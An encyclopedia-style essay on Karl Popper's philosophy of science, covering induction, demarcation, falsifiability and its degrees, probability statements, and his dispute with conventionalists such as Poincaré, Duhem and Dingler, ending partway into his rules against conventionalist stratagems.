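# Popper on falsifiability, convention and World Three

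## The problems of induction and demarcation

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher who taught for most of his career at the London School of Economics and wrote mainly about science and politics. He held that scientific theories are conjectures, which scientists can test and sometimes refute, but which no amount of evidence can prove true. He counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

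Two problems underlie this thesis. The problem of induction, which Popper named after David Hume, is the question of what justifies inferring a general law from observed cases. The problem of demarcation, which he named after Immanuel Kant, is how to distinguish empirical science from everything else, including logic, mathematics and metaphysics.

### Life and main works

Popper grew up in Vienna, the son of a lawyer. He enrolled at the university there in 1918, trained for a time as a cabinetmaker, qualified as a schoolteacher and took a doctorate in 1928 with a thesis on the psychology of thinking. In 1937, the year before Germany annexed Austria, he left for a teaching post in Christchurch, New Zealand. He moved to London in 1946 and retired in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was combative and hostile to anything short of full acceptance of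 his ideas, and he became increasingly isolated among his colleagues.

Popper's first book, *Logik der Forschung*, appeared in Vienna in the autumn of 1934, though its title page gives 1935. Popper (1959) published his own English translation as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He left the original text unchanged and added his second thoughts in starred footnotes and new appendices. The English book therefore contains views he held at thirty-two and views he held in his fifties, which are not always consistent.

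Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) collects essays and lectures on the growth of knowledge. Scholars usually cite the London edition, which is dated 1963. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) and the lecture *Three Worlds* (1978), Popper placed theories in a "World Three" of human products that exist apart from anyone's beliefs.

### Why observed cases do not prove a law

If someone has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, it does not follow that all swans are white, since the next one may be black. Hume argued that the laws of physics likewise do not follow from past observations, and that no further assumption justifies the inference without begging the question.

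Ter Hark (2004) lays out the problem of induction in *Popper, Otto Selz, and the Rise of Evolutionary Epistemology*. Anyone who reasons from past cases to new ones assumes that the new cases will resemble the past ones. Logic does not justify this assumption, because we can conceive of nature changing its course without contradiction. Experience does not justify it either, because we have observed nature's uniformity only in past cases, and extending it to future cases relies on the same assumption.

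Popper restated the argument as a regress. A "principle of induction" would be a premise that, when added to the observations, made the step to the law logically acceptable. If this principle were a truth of logic, inductive inferences would simply be deductions, and there would be no problem of induction. Since it is not, a person could deny it without self-contradiction, and it needs support. But the principle is universal, and experience could support it only by another induction. That induction would need a higher-order principle, which would also need support, and so on without end. Kant had tried to stop the regress by arguing that one such principle, that every event has a cause, is valid prior to all experience. Popper thought the attempt ingenious but unsuccessful.

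Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science whom Popper quotes at length, held that science reaches only degrees of probability, never truth or falsity. On this view, a thousand white swans do not prove the law that all swans are white, but they may make it probable. Popper replied that the problem of induction remains. If the thousand observations are said to give the law a probability of 95 per cent, some rule has to connect evidence of this kind with a probability of this size, because the observation reports do not contain that figure. The rule also has to hold for cases that nobody has examined. If experience is to support the rule, the regress starts again with a slightly different principle. Calling the rule itself merely probable does not help, because that probability needs a rule too. The regress stops only if we accept some rule without support from experience, as Kant did.

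The one way out of this dilemma is to start from probabilities that are not based on experience. Calculating from them involves no regress, and many later philosophers and statisticians have taken this approach. In doing so, they give up the claim that observation alone produced the result.

Reichenbach also appealed to practice, arguing that all of science accepts the principle of induction and that nobody seriously doubts it in daily life. Popper replied that the whole of science might be mistaken. He credited Hume with separating what people do from what they are entitled to do.

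Popper disagreed with Hume, however, about how people actually come to believe in laws. Hume had concluded that such belief comes from habit, which repetition builds up. Popper objected that a single experience can be enough, and cited a report in which an experimenter held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some puppies. They sniffed once and fled. Days later they bounded away, sneezing, at the mere sight of a cigarette or a rolled piece of white paper. This one report is weak evidence, but Popper also had a logical argument. No two events are exactly alike, so the second counts as a repetition of the first only for a creature that already treats the two as similar, as the puppies did with the paper. Some expectation must therefore come before the first repetition, so repetition cannot be the source of all expectations.

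Popper's argument rules out a mind that begins with nothing and is gradually shaped by repeated regularities, which was enough for his purposes. A defender of Hume could still grant that animals have inborn standards of similarity and give habit a large role in whatever they learn afterwards. Popper proposed that people and animals jump to conclusions first and drop them later if observation goes against them.

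Refuting a scientific law, unlike establishing one, requires no induction. Observing a thousand white swans does not prove that all swans are white, but a true report of one black swan deductively implies that the law is false. Popper built his answer to Hume on this asymmetry. Empiricists hold that only experience can decide whether a scientific statement is true or false, while Hume showed that experience cannot establish a law. Popper argued that these claims conflict only if scientific statements must be verifiable as well as falsifiable. He required only that they be falsifiable, and so argued that science can do without the justification for induction that Hume had shown to be missing.

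### The verification criterion of meaning

Popper considered demarcation the more fundamental of his two problems because empiricists clung to induction in the belief that it distinguished science from speculation. Reichenbach warned that without a principle of induction, science would lose the right to distinguish its theories from the inventions of poets. Anyone who gives up induction therefore needs another way to distinguish science from speculation.

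In Vienna the leading candidate was verification. The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who met around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and 1930s. Its members included Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath. Popper, who was not a member, called them positivists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, their criterion was that a statement is cognitively meaningful if and only if it is possible, in principle, to verify it. A claim about where a medium-sized object is located meets this criterion because one can go and look, but a claim about the fundamental nature of causation does not, so it counts as meaningless rather than false. Friedrich Waismann, another member, went as far as to identify the meaning of a statement with the method of verifying it.

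Popper traced the verification test to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), in which every meaningful proposition is a combination of elementary ones that picture simple facts. On Popper's reading, the elementary propositions are observation reports. His objection follows directly from Hume. A law of nature covers all places and times, so no finite number of observation reports entails it. Nobody can therefore verify a law, so laws fail the test, and the positivists, as Popper put it, "annihilate natural science along with" the metaphysics the test was meant to remove.

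Schlick, one of Popper's opponents, had already accepted this consequence in 1931 and credited it to Wittgenstein. He wrote that a natural law is not strictly a statement but a prescription for forming statements. A physicist would use it like a recipe, to get from one set of observation reports to the next prediction. This disposes of Hume's problem, because nobody has to show that a prescription is true. But a prescription cannot be false either, so no observation can contradict it. Popper wanted laws to be claims about the world that might turn out to be wrong, and Schlick's proposal rules this out.

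Popper also thought the criterion too generous in some cases, since it failed to exclude astrology, which could cite a large stock of horoscopes and biographies as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further difficulties. "Unicorns exist" passes because one sighting would verify it, although no search could ever show it to be false. The criterion also seems to fail its own test, as there is no way to verify it. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a positivist can answer that the criterion is a recommendation about how to use the word "meaningful", and recommendations do not need verifying. Carnap had moved to a similar position by 1934, and Popper acknowledged in a late addition to his book that his criticism no longer applied to Carnap. Popper, who went on to make a recommendation of his own, objected to those who presented theirs as a discovery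 about the nature of things.

Popper recommended replacing verifiability with falsifiability, the possibility that some observation report contradicts the theory. Members of the Vienna Circle took him to be offering a new criterion of meaning. Popper protested for decades that his line between science and non-science ran "inside meaningful language, not around it". The denial of a meaningful statement is surely meaningful too, but the denial of a falsifiable statement may not be falsifiable. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, while its denial, "somewhere, at some time, there is a swan that is not white", is not, because no search could cover every place and time. If falsifiability were the test of meaning, a meaningful statement would have a meaningless denial. Popper also had no wish to abolish metaphysics. He pointed out that speculative atomism had helped physics along, and he doubted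 that discovery was possible without faith in ideas that science could not yet support.

### Popper's account of 1919

Popper gave a much more personal account of where the problem of demarcation came from in a 1953 lecture in Cambridge, which he published as *Philosophy of Science: a Personal Report* (1957) and later used to open *Conjectures and Refutations*. After the collapse of the Austrian Empire, students in Vienna were arguing about Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Popper did some work with children for Adler, and in 1919 he described to him a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case presumably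 made it thousand-and-one-fold.

What struck Popper was that the admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler found confirmation everywhere, whatever happened. Einstein's theory, by contrast, had just survived a test during a solar eclipse that it might have failed. Popper, in *Unended Quest*, his autobiography of the 1970s, recalled being most impressed by a remark of Einstein's that general relativity would be untenable if a certain shift in spectral lines did not exist. He concluded by the end of 1919, he wrote, that the scientific attitude was the critical one, which looks for tests that could refute a theory. (Whether he was fair to Marx and Freud is a matter of dispute.)

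Popper gives Marx, Freud and Adler roughly equal weight in the lecture, but in the autobiography he focuses on Marxism and describes the two psychologists as "of minor importance". He had been a communist for two or three months in the spring of 1919, until several young workers were shot dead at a demonstration in Vienna. He felt that as a Marxist he shared responsibility for their deaths, and asked himself whether he really knew that the theory's claims were true.

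The dates call for caution because Popper was recalling all of this more than thirty years later. The philosopher of science John Norton, annotating a copy of the lecture, labelled its opening the "creation myth" of a great discovery. Ter Hark found no document from 1919 that shows what Popper's solution then was, and no trace of the demarcation problem in the earliest manuscripts of the 1920s. In a thesis of 1927, which Popper later cited as an early criticism of Hume, he described his own method as "essentially inductive". Ter Hark concludes that the deductive theory of trial and error did not take shape before 1929. Popper conceded part of this, saying that he saw the link between demarcation and induction only after some years and named the problem of demarcation in 1928 or 1929. His 1934 book fits the later dating, since he argues at length there with Schlick, Wittgenstein and Reichenbach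 but mentions psychoanalysts only in passing. The memory of 1919 may well be sincere, but it is poor evidence for when he formulated the theory, though the arguments about induction and verification do not depend on it.

### Convention and objective truth

Popper gave agreement and decision a large place in science. A convention is something that people settle by agreement or decision rather than by proof or observation alone. In 1934 he called his criterion of demarcation "a proposal for an agreement or convention", and compared the rules of scientific method to the rules of chess. He thought that scientists test their theories against basic statements, which are singular statements that something observable is the case at a given place and time. He held that experience may prompt scientists to accept a basic statement but cannot justify it. They accept it by decision, so to that extent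 it is a convention too. Popper wrote that it is these decisions that "settle the fate of theories".

Yet he rejected conventionalism, the view that the basic laws of science are definitions or agreements and so cannot be refuted by experience. He associated it with Henri Poincaré, Pierre Duhem and Hugo Dingler. In one of his examples, a conventionalist treats melting at about 335°C as part of what "lead" means. A metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would then not be lead, so it could not refute the law that lead melts at about 335°C. Popper answered that the law is about an element with a certain atomic structure, whatever people call it, and could be false. He conceded that conventionalism was consistent but found it "quite unacceptable", because conventionalists wanted a system with final foundations, while he wanted science to make discoveries.

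Popper held that science aims at truth, and that truth does not depend on what anyone agrees to. He compared accepting a basic statement to a jury's reaching a verdict. The jurors follow rules whose chief purpose is to find out what happened, but their agreement alone does not make the verdict true, which is why the law allows a court to quash it. In an addendum of 1972 he described his standpoint as realist and objectivist.

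Popper said he differed from the conventionalists in that they applied agreement to universal laws, whereas he applied it only to singular statements. But scientists test laws against these singular statements. If they reject a law because they have agreed to accept a report that contradicts it, Popper has to explain why their agreement does not indirectly decide about the law too, and what it means to say that they could all agree and still be wrong.

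## Falsifiability as a logical property of theories

Popper reserved the word "falsifiability" for a logical relation between a theory and the basic statements that contradict it, which holds whether or not anyone accepts those statements. "There is a white raven in the New York zoo today" contradicts "All ravens are black" even if no such raven exists and nobody has ever claimed that one does. A falsifiable theory may therefore be true, and it remains falsifiable after scientists have refuted it. He used "falsification" for the decision to treat a theory as refuted, which scientists make after accepting basic statements that contradict it. He wanted that decision to rest on an effect that others could reproduce, not just a few stray reports.

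### Potential falsifiers

Popper defines falsifiability in terms of the class of all possible basic statements. This class contains every conceivable report of an observable event, true or false, so many of its members contradict one another. A theory is falsifiable, or "empirical", if it unambiguously divides the class into two non-empty subclasses: the basic statements it rules out, called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits.

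"It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has no potential falsifiers, because it is consistent with every possible report about tomorrow's weather. "It will rain here tomorrow" has some, such as a report that it stayed dry here all day. By Popper's criterion, the first sentence lies outside empirical science, along with the rest of logic, although it is meaningful and true.

A theory also has to permit something, which rules out self-contradictory theories. If a theory implies both p and not-p, it implies every statement q, because p implies "p or q", which, together with not-p, implies q. Such a theory contradicts every basic statement, so any observation would refute it.

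A theory implies that its potential falsifiers are false, but it does not imply that the statements it permits are true. For example, "All planets move in circles" permits either of two reports that place Mars at different positions tonight, but it implies neither report.

Popper required basic statements to have the form "There is a so-and-so in region k", where k is a particular place and time. He left "observable" undefined, but suggested that "an event involving position and movement of macroscopic physical bodies" would do as a substitute. "There is no raven in region k" does not have the required form, so it is not a basic statement. The restriction prevents laws from passing tests too easily. "All swans are white" implies that, in any given place, either there is no swan or there is a white one. If statements like that counted as tests, the law would pass wherever there are no swans,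 which is almost everywhere, and "All swans are black" would pass in the same places.

Popper considered several simpler definitions that try to identify empirical theories by what follows from them. The most obvious is that a theory is empirical if we can deduce singular statements from it. But a law alone implies no such statements. For example, we can't deduce where Mars will be from the law that planets move in circles unless we add initial conditions, such as its recorded positions.

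If the definition allows initial conditions, it admits too much. "Twice two is four" and "Here is a black raven" together imply "Here is a raven", so arithmetic would count as an empirical theory. Requiring the theory and initial conditions to imply more than the initial conditions alone excludes this case, since "Here is a raven" already follows from "Here is a black raven". But this requirement still admits metaphysical statements. "Every occurrence has a cause" and "A catastrophe is occurring here" together imply that this catastrophe has a cause, which neither implies alone.

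This last conclusion is inadequate because nobody can check it by observation. The theory has to yield new *basic* statements, and Popper showed that this requirement is equivalent to falsifiability. Suppose a theory, together with the report that there is a pointer at a certain place, implies that a pointer is moving there. Then the basic statement "There is a pointer at rest at that place" contradicts the theory. In general, if a theory and one basic statement together imply a second, which does not follow from the first alone, then the theory rules out the case in which the first is true and the second false. A theory that makes observable predictions therefore has potential falsifiers, and the converse also holds.

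### Why one counterexample is enough

By *modus tollens*, an old rule of deductive logic, if a theory t implies a prediction p, and p is false, then t is false. Suppose an astronomer assumes the law that all planets move in circles and has three recorded positions of Mars. Only one circle passes through three points, so the law and the records together imply that the next position will lie on that circle. If the next position is off the circle, the law or at least one of the records is false. If it is on the circle, the law still does not follow, because countless other curves pass through the same four points.

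Popper stressed that *modus tollens* refutes the whole system from which the prediction came, including the initial conditions. It does not establish which premise the astronomer should give up, so a defender of the law may be able to reject a different premise instead.

A law can clash with a single observation because it is a prohibition. In one of Popper's examples, the law of conservation of energy amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine". Every universal law likewise denies an existence claim, and refuting the law verifies that claim. Finding a white raven refutes "All ravens are black" and verifies "There are ravens that are not black".

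Universal laws can be refuted but not verified, and pure existence claims can be verified but not refuted, so Popper conceded that the logical relations are symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because science uses singular statements as its tests and is mainly interested in laws. This concession helps separate logic from convention in his account. As a matter of logic, singular statements can contradict a law but never imply it. Popper's proposal to count only refutable statements as scientific is a convention, which others may decline.

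### Degrees of falsifiability

Popper compared the falsifiability of theories by inclusion. One theory is more falsifiable than another if it rules out everything the other rules out, and something more. Counting potential falsifiers would not work, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. For example, a law that forbids white ravens forbids them at every place and time, and in combination with anything else.

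His example uses four possible laws about closed orbits:

- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

A circle is a special kind of ellipse, and planets are a special kind of heavenly body. The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles therefore implies three others, that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, that all planets move in circles, and that all planets move in ellipses. Any observation that refuted one of those three would refute it too. It is the most falsifiable of the four because it is both the most general and the most precise. The law that all planets move in ellipses is the least falsifiable.

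Inclusion does not rank the remaining two, "All planets move in circles" and "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses". A planet in an elongated elliptical orbit would refute only the first, and a comet in an egg-shaped orbit would refute only the second.

For cases like these Popper also compared theories by how much information is needed to refute them. A circle in a given plane has three adjustable quantities: the two coordinates of its centre and its radius. Someone who believes that a planet moves in a circle can adjust these to fit three observed positions, so a refutation needs at least four. An ellipse has five adjustable quantities, because its two axes may differ in length and it may point in any direction. Popper concluded that refuting an elliptical orbit takes at least six positions. Parabolas have four adjustable quantities, so they fall between circles and ellipses. The method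 of inclusion could not have ranked them there, because no circle is a parabola.

These figures are counts of adjustable quantities, and some unusual sets of fewer positions can also refute a hypothesis. No circle or ellipse passes through three points on an exactly straight line, and no ellipse passes through four points if one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Circles still rank above ellipses by inclusion, because a set of positions that fits no ellipse fits no circle either. Where the two methods disagree, Popper gave priority to inclusion.

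Popper concluded that demanding testable theories also means demanding more exact measurement. For example, if an elliptical orbit is so nearly circular that no instrument can detect the difference, astronomers cannot decide between the circular and elliptical hypotheses until their instruments improve.

Popper gave tautologies and metaphysical statements a falsifiability of 0 and contradictions a falsifiability of 1, with empirical statements in between. He did not think all empirical statements could go on a single scale. Any numbers assigned to them would be arbitrary, but the ordering mattered to him. A theory that rules out more has more empirical content and is, for the same reason, less probable on purely logical grounds.

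Popper thought that the history of astronomy illustrated the advantage of starting with an easily refutable theory. Johannes Kepler first assumed that planetary orbits were circular, and Popper called the refutation of this assumption Kepler's "first real success" because it gave him a definite result to work from. Popper suggested that Kepler might have got nowhere if he had begun with a more flexible curve. This is speculation about a single case. Kepler was attached to circles as perfect figures, and Popper did not claim that he chose them for their testability.

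### Claims that something exists

"There are white ravens" has no potential falsifiers, since no report from one place can show that there are none elsewhere. Popper therefore classified pure existence claims as metaphysical. He admitted that this might seem to conflict with scientific practice, because the periodic table implies that elements with certain atomic numbers exist, and chemists have searched for them.

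Popper replied that chemists need more than the bare claim that element 72 exists. Attempts to find the element, now called hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Bohr's theory consisted of falsifiable universal laws. In a later note, Popper made explicit that only an *isolated* existence claim can never be falsifiable. An existence claim that is part of a theory may add to what the theory rules out.

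This works well for hafnium, but less well for atoms. John Norton points out in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that for most of the history of atomism its supporters had to posit atoms far too small to detect, which made the theory unfalsifiable. Norton thinks this was a proper cause for concern, but that it would have been "ham-fisted" to classify atomism as pseudoscience along with the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism. Popper did not do that, since he credited speculative atomism with helping physics. But his definition puts early atomism and spiritualism in the same category, so some further standard is needed to tell a promising speculation from a fantasy.

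Popper also allowed that an unscientific theory could become scientific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his examples was Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun, which at first yielded no predictions that could have refuted it and became scientific when astronomers found ways of testing it. This fits awkwardly with the idea that falsifiability is a logical property of the theory, because the logical relations between a fixed theory and the basic statements do not change over time. The other assumptions that astronomers could combine with the theory must have changed instead. Strictly speaking, then, falsifiability often belongs to a whole system of statements rather than to the theory the system is named after.

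A further difficulty is that observation has already verified some existence claims. "There are black swans" follows from any correct report of a black swan, yet it is not empirical by Popper's criterion. He answered that following from a basic statement does not make a statement empirical, since tautologies also follow from basic statements. The comparison is weak because a tautology follows from every report, whereas "There are black swans" follows only from some. Observation is therefore relevant to it in a way that it is not relevant to logic. A better reply would be that science loses little by excluding such claims. The report of a particular black swan on a particular river is testable, and it implies the general claim.

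The denial of a falsifiable law is an existence claim, so it is not falsifiable either. Konstantin Genin, a philosopher who works on statistical inference, gives the example of bread in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022). One bad day would refute "Bread will always nourish", but no number of good days would refute "Bread will cease to nourish on some day in the future". (If the claim is that bread will cease to nourish some time next week, seven good days refute it.)

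This is an objection to falsifiability as a criterion of meaning, but Popper considered it harmless to a criterion of science, and he was right. It is a little odd that someone who asserts a law makes an empirical claim while someone who merely denies it does not. But the critic can make the denial empirical by saying where the exception is, which is a reasonable thing to ask.

### Mixed statements and attached claims

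"Every metal has a melting point" combines a universal claim with an existence claim: for every metal, there is some temperature at which it melts. Popper's follower John Watkins called such sentences "all-and-some statements". Tungsten is still solid at 3,000°C, but this does not refute the generalisation, because a metal that is solid at one temperature may melt at a higher one, as tungsten does. The same reasoning applies at any temperature where a metal is still solid.

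Critics cited all-and-some statements against Popper because many of them are plainly scientific. Popper replied in a later note that the form alone does not make a statement unfalsifiable. "Every toss that lands heads is followed immediately by one that lands tails" has the same form, and two heads in a row refute it. Such statements are unfalsifiable when nothing limits how far one may have to look. By this test, "Every metal melts at some temperature below 4,000°C" is falsifiable, but "Every metal has a melting point" is not.

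The diagnosis is correct, but it implies that a familiar generalisation of chemistry, that every metal has a melting point, is not empirical when taken alone. Popper could soften this by pointing out, as he did in another context, that an unfalsifiable statement may follow from a falsifiable one. The generalisation follows from the claim that every metal melts below 4,000°C. Chemists can therefore accept the vaguer statement as a consequence of a more exact one that they can test.

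But if unfalsifiable statements may enter science as parts or consequences of a falsifiable system, it is not obvious what would keep any of them out. If someone adds to Newton's theory the claim that the universe has a hidden purpose, the combined theory has all the potential falsifiers of the original, so it satisfies the definition of falsifiability.

Popper had raised this objection himself against criteria of meaning. If a sentence is meaningful whenever it has testable consequences, then attaching nonsense to a meaningful sentence produces another meaningful sentence, which is absurd. He then applied the same argument to his own criterion and concluded that it was harmless. A testable theory with an untestable addition is still testable, and he thought that real theories, including Newton's, might well contain metaphysical elements. He knew of no strict rule for removing these. But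 if scientists manage to restate a theory as a testable part joined to an untestable one, they can drop the untestable part.

Popper's comparison of theories by what they rule out strengthens this answer. Adding a hidden purpose to Newton's theory rules out no further observations, so it adds nothing to the theory's empirical content. The claim that element 72 exists, however, can help to yield new predictions when combined with Bohr's theory. The useful question is therefore whether a system rules out more with the claim than without it.

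That is enough to expose a claim that someone has tacked on to a theory. It helps less when an untestable idea is so bound up with the rest of a theory that nobody can say what the theory would be without it. Another drawback of this answer is that a theory can be falsifiable even when some of its parts are not, so its success in tests does not automatically support everything it contains.

### Probability statements

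Suppose that a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. The probability of this is about 1 in 10^301, which is greater than zero, so the report of 1,000 heads does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and nor would a report of a longer run. The hypothesis even implies that someone who kept tossing the coin should expect such a run eventually.

Popper accepted that probability statements have no potential falsifiers. Since physicists use them constantly and with great success, he wrote, this must appear "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method". He traced part of the problem to their all-and-some form. The hypothesis that a coin is fair, for example, implies that after every toss there will eventually be another head, but it sets no limit on how long that may take.

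He also showed that, without restrictions on their use, such statements could "explain" any regularity at all. Suppose that particles move entirely at random. There is a minute probability that all the particles in some region will, for a time, move just as the law of gravity requires. If the universe lasts long enough, such a period becomes almost certain, and one can "explain" gravity by saying that we live in such a period. Popper regarded this kind of explanation as metaphysics.

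Popper's remedy was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. In practice they treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if the theory had ruled them out. A physicist whose coin kept landing heads would reject the hypothesis that it was fair, although logic does not require this.

The rule needs some account of how improbable an outcome must be before it can be disregarded. Popper argued that for the large-scale effects of physics the exact threshold makes almost no difference, and a calculation with coins supports this. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10^20 times, a number comparable to the molecules in a few cubic centimetres of air. Someone who disregards the most extreme outcomes, up to a total probability of one in a thousand, will expect the proportion of heads to lie within about 2 parts in ten billion of one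 half. With a threshold of one in a million million, the margin grows only to about 4 parts in ten billion.

With small samples, however, the two thresholds can give different results. For 100 tosses, the first allows between 34 and 66 heads and the second between 16 and 84, so 75 heads falls outside the first range but inside the second. Popper later admitted that cases other than the extreme ones call for "very subtle statistical methods".

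Besides setting a threshold, scientists have to choose which improbable outcomes count against a hypothesis. Every particular sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is exactly as improbable as 1,000 heads, so if they ruled out all improbable outcomes, they would have to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair whatever happened. The statistician Ronald Fisher and the philosopher Donald Gillies each proposed a standard way to choose, and in 1972 Popper called Gillies's work a new solution. But as Genin explains, Jerzy Neyman and later Michael Redhead objected that there is more than one way to choose. Competing conventions may even lead to conflicting conclusions for every possible sample.

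Genin suggests asking which statistical hypotheses are refutable at all, rather than when data have refuted one. On one version of his definition, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for any chance of error above zero, there is a test that keeps the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true at or below that level for every sample size. The test's chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false must also approach 1 as the sample grows.

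"This coin is fair" meets both conditions, but "This coin is not exactly fair" does not, because a very slightly biased coin behaves almost like a fair one. The asymmetry between a law and its denial therefore reappears. Genin proves that several definitions, some stricter than others, pick out the same hypotheses, which suggests that the boundary does not depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

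Genin's answer is better than Popper's, but it replaces his definition. Genin defines falsifiability in terms of the error rates of tests, whereas Popper defined it in terms of contradiction between statements. Even on Genin's account, a sample that leads a statistician to reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair does not contradict that hypothesis, so probability statements remain unfalsifiable by Popper's standard. Popper could admit them to science only by adding a decision about which outcomes to neglect. Logic determines which reports would count against a law like "All ravens are black", and scientists have to agree only on whether to accept such a report. They need a convention even to determine which reports would count against a statistical hypothesis.

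## How a theory can be shielded from refutation

A report of a white raven contradicts "All ravens are black" only if the word "raven" keeps its meaning. A zoologist who decides that nothing white counts as a raven can accept that the white bird exists and still keep the law. Conventionalists held that scientists can always protect a basic law by some move of this kind, so no observation forces them to give it up. Popper agreed that they can, and concluded that a logical definition of falsifiability was not enough and that scientists also need rules about how to treat a theory that observations seem to contradict.

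### Poincaré, Duhem and Dingler

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) came to conventionalism through geometry. Wilholt (2012), in *Conventionalism*, retells one of his thought experiments, about a world inside a sphere of radius R. The temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², and every body expands and contracts in proportion to the temperature. As the inhabitants walk outwards, they shrink along with their steps and rulers, so they never reach the edge and conclude that their world is infinite. Light follows curved paths, but if the inhabitants assume that the paths are straight, they will find that the angles of a large triangle add up to less than 180° and adopt a non-Euclidean geometry. A dissenter could keep Euclid's geometry by claiming that rulers shrink and light bends, and this description would fit every measurement equally well.

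Poincaré concluded that physicists choose a geometry by convention, and he expected them to keep Euclid's because it is the simplest. He took the same view of a few principles of mechanics. He thought "Force equals mass times acceleration" had become a definition of force, so no experiment could refute it. He also explained how astronomers could protect the law of gravitation if observations of the stars seemed to contradict it. They could treat "Gravitation obeys Newton's law" as a definition and give up the assumption that gravitation is the only force acting on the stars.

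Poincaré limited how far the principles of physics could be treated as conventions. Experiments had led physicists to these principles, so the conventions were not arbitrary. A principle could also outlive its usefulness. Uebel (1998) points out in *Fact, Hypothesis and Convention in Poincaré and Duhem* that Poincaré thought experience would then have condemned the principle without directly contradicting it. When the younger philosopher Édouard Le Roy treated scientific laws in general as conventions, Poincaré objected.

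Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and historian of science, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. Popper names Duhem and Poincaré as chief representatives of conventionalism, but many historians now reject this pairing. Stump writes in *French Conventionalism* that neither man called his view any kind of "ism", and that Schlick probably started the habit of treating them as allies. Maiocchi (1990) goes further in *Pierre Duhem's The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, calling Duhem's main work a book against conventionalism.

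Duhem denied that the principles of mechanics were safe from testing, because physicists test them along with the rest of their theory. Le Roy had argued that when an experiment goes against a law, we say that the law does not apply to that case. Duhem answered that experience had then taught physicists something about the conditions under which the law holds. He also rejected the view, which Popper attributes to conventionalists, that scientists choose theories mainly for their simplicity. He held that sixteenth-century astronomers adopted Copernicus's system because it gave them more precise tables, and he preferred the new thermodynamics to the older mechanics although it was more complicated. Historians still disagree about the details of his position. Duhem had relied on simplicity in a paper of 1892, and Uebel thinks that he continued to regard the preference for simple theories as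 a convention.

Popper's description of conventionalism best fits Hugo Dingler, a German philosopher who wanted science to rest on ultimate grounds and saw the physics of his day as the "total collapse of science". On this view, scientists lay down the basic laws before they measure anything. A clock counts as accurate only if its movements agree with the axioms of mechanics, so no clock reading can refute those axioms. Popper objected that conventionalists will always defend the established system in a crisis. This objection is fair to Dingler, but not to Duhem, who expected physicists to keep correcting their theories indefinitely.

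The confusion matters because Duhem's argument does not assume that any law is a definition. Someone who thinks, as Popper did, that every law is a claim about the world and may be false still has to answer Duhem's argument.

### What Popper conceded

A conventionalist makes the melting point of lead part of the definition of lead. Popper took this example from the philosopher Hans Cornelius. Like Schlick's proposal that laws are prescriptions, Cornelius's view eliminates the problem of induction.

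Later measurements put the melting point of lead at about 327°C rather than 335°C. If Popper is right, chemists who had believed the higher figure were wrong and corrected their mistake. A strict follower of Cornelius has to say either that the metal in their laboratories had never been lead, or that they had changed the meaning of the word. This is an odd way to describe a better measurement, but it involves no contradiction.

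Popper accepted this, calling the objections of an imaginary conventionalist "incontestable". He admitted that nobody can tell from a system's logical form whether it is a set of testable claims or disguised definitions. This limits his claim that falsifiability is a logical property. A theory has definite potential falsifiers only if its users keep the meanings of its terms fixed and do not use the theory itself to decide what falls under them. Whether they do so depends on how they respond when an observation contradicts the theory. Popper therefore thought that the only way to avoid conventionalism was to decide not to use its methods. When a system is under threat, he wrote, "we will never save it by any kind of *conventionalist stratagem*".

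### The stratagems and the rules against them

A conventionalist stratagem is a move that saves a theory from refutation without making it more testable. Popper listed four and proposed a rule against each. The rules serve what he called the supreme rule of method, which is that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification.

| Stratagem | Popper's rule |
|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary hypothesis that restores agreement with observation | Accept the hypothesis only if it makes the system more testable |
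| Change the definition of a term | Treat the result as a new system and test it afresh; never change the usage of a term tacitly |
| Doubt the competence or honesty of the experimenter | Accept a repeatable experiment unless counter-experiments tell against it |
| Doubt the skill of the theoretician, who may have missed a way to derive the result from the old theory | Disregard appeals to derivations that nobody has yet found |

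Each of these moves is sometimes reasonable, and Popper said so about several of them. Physicists may be right to distrust a report of occult phenomena, or to attribute a single measurement that nobody can repeat to error. Popper did not think the list was complete, and he warned that the temptation to invent new stratagems was strongest in psychology and sociology.

The rule about missing derivations looks too strict. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used Newton's law to calculate how fast the point in the Moon's orbit farthest from the Earth should move round the Earth. He got only about half the observed rate, and proposed changing the law. Two years later he extended the calculation and got the full rate. Anyone who had kept Newton's law in 1747 because a better calculation might turn up would have been right, even though they would have broken Popper's rule. Popper could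 reply that the possibility of a better calculation deserved no weight until Clairaut had produced one. That is a reasonable rule about what counts as an answer to an objection, but it does not follow that scientists should abandon a theory whenever they lack an answer.

Popper gave most attention to auxiliary hypotheses. His model of a good one was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, according to which no two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state. When physicists added it to the quantum theory of the atom, the theory ruled out much that it had previously allowed, such as a third electron joining the two that fill the lowest level.

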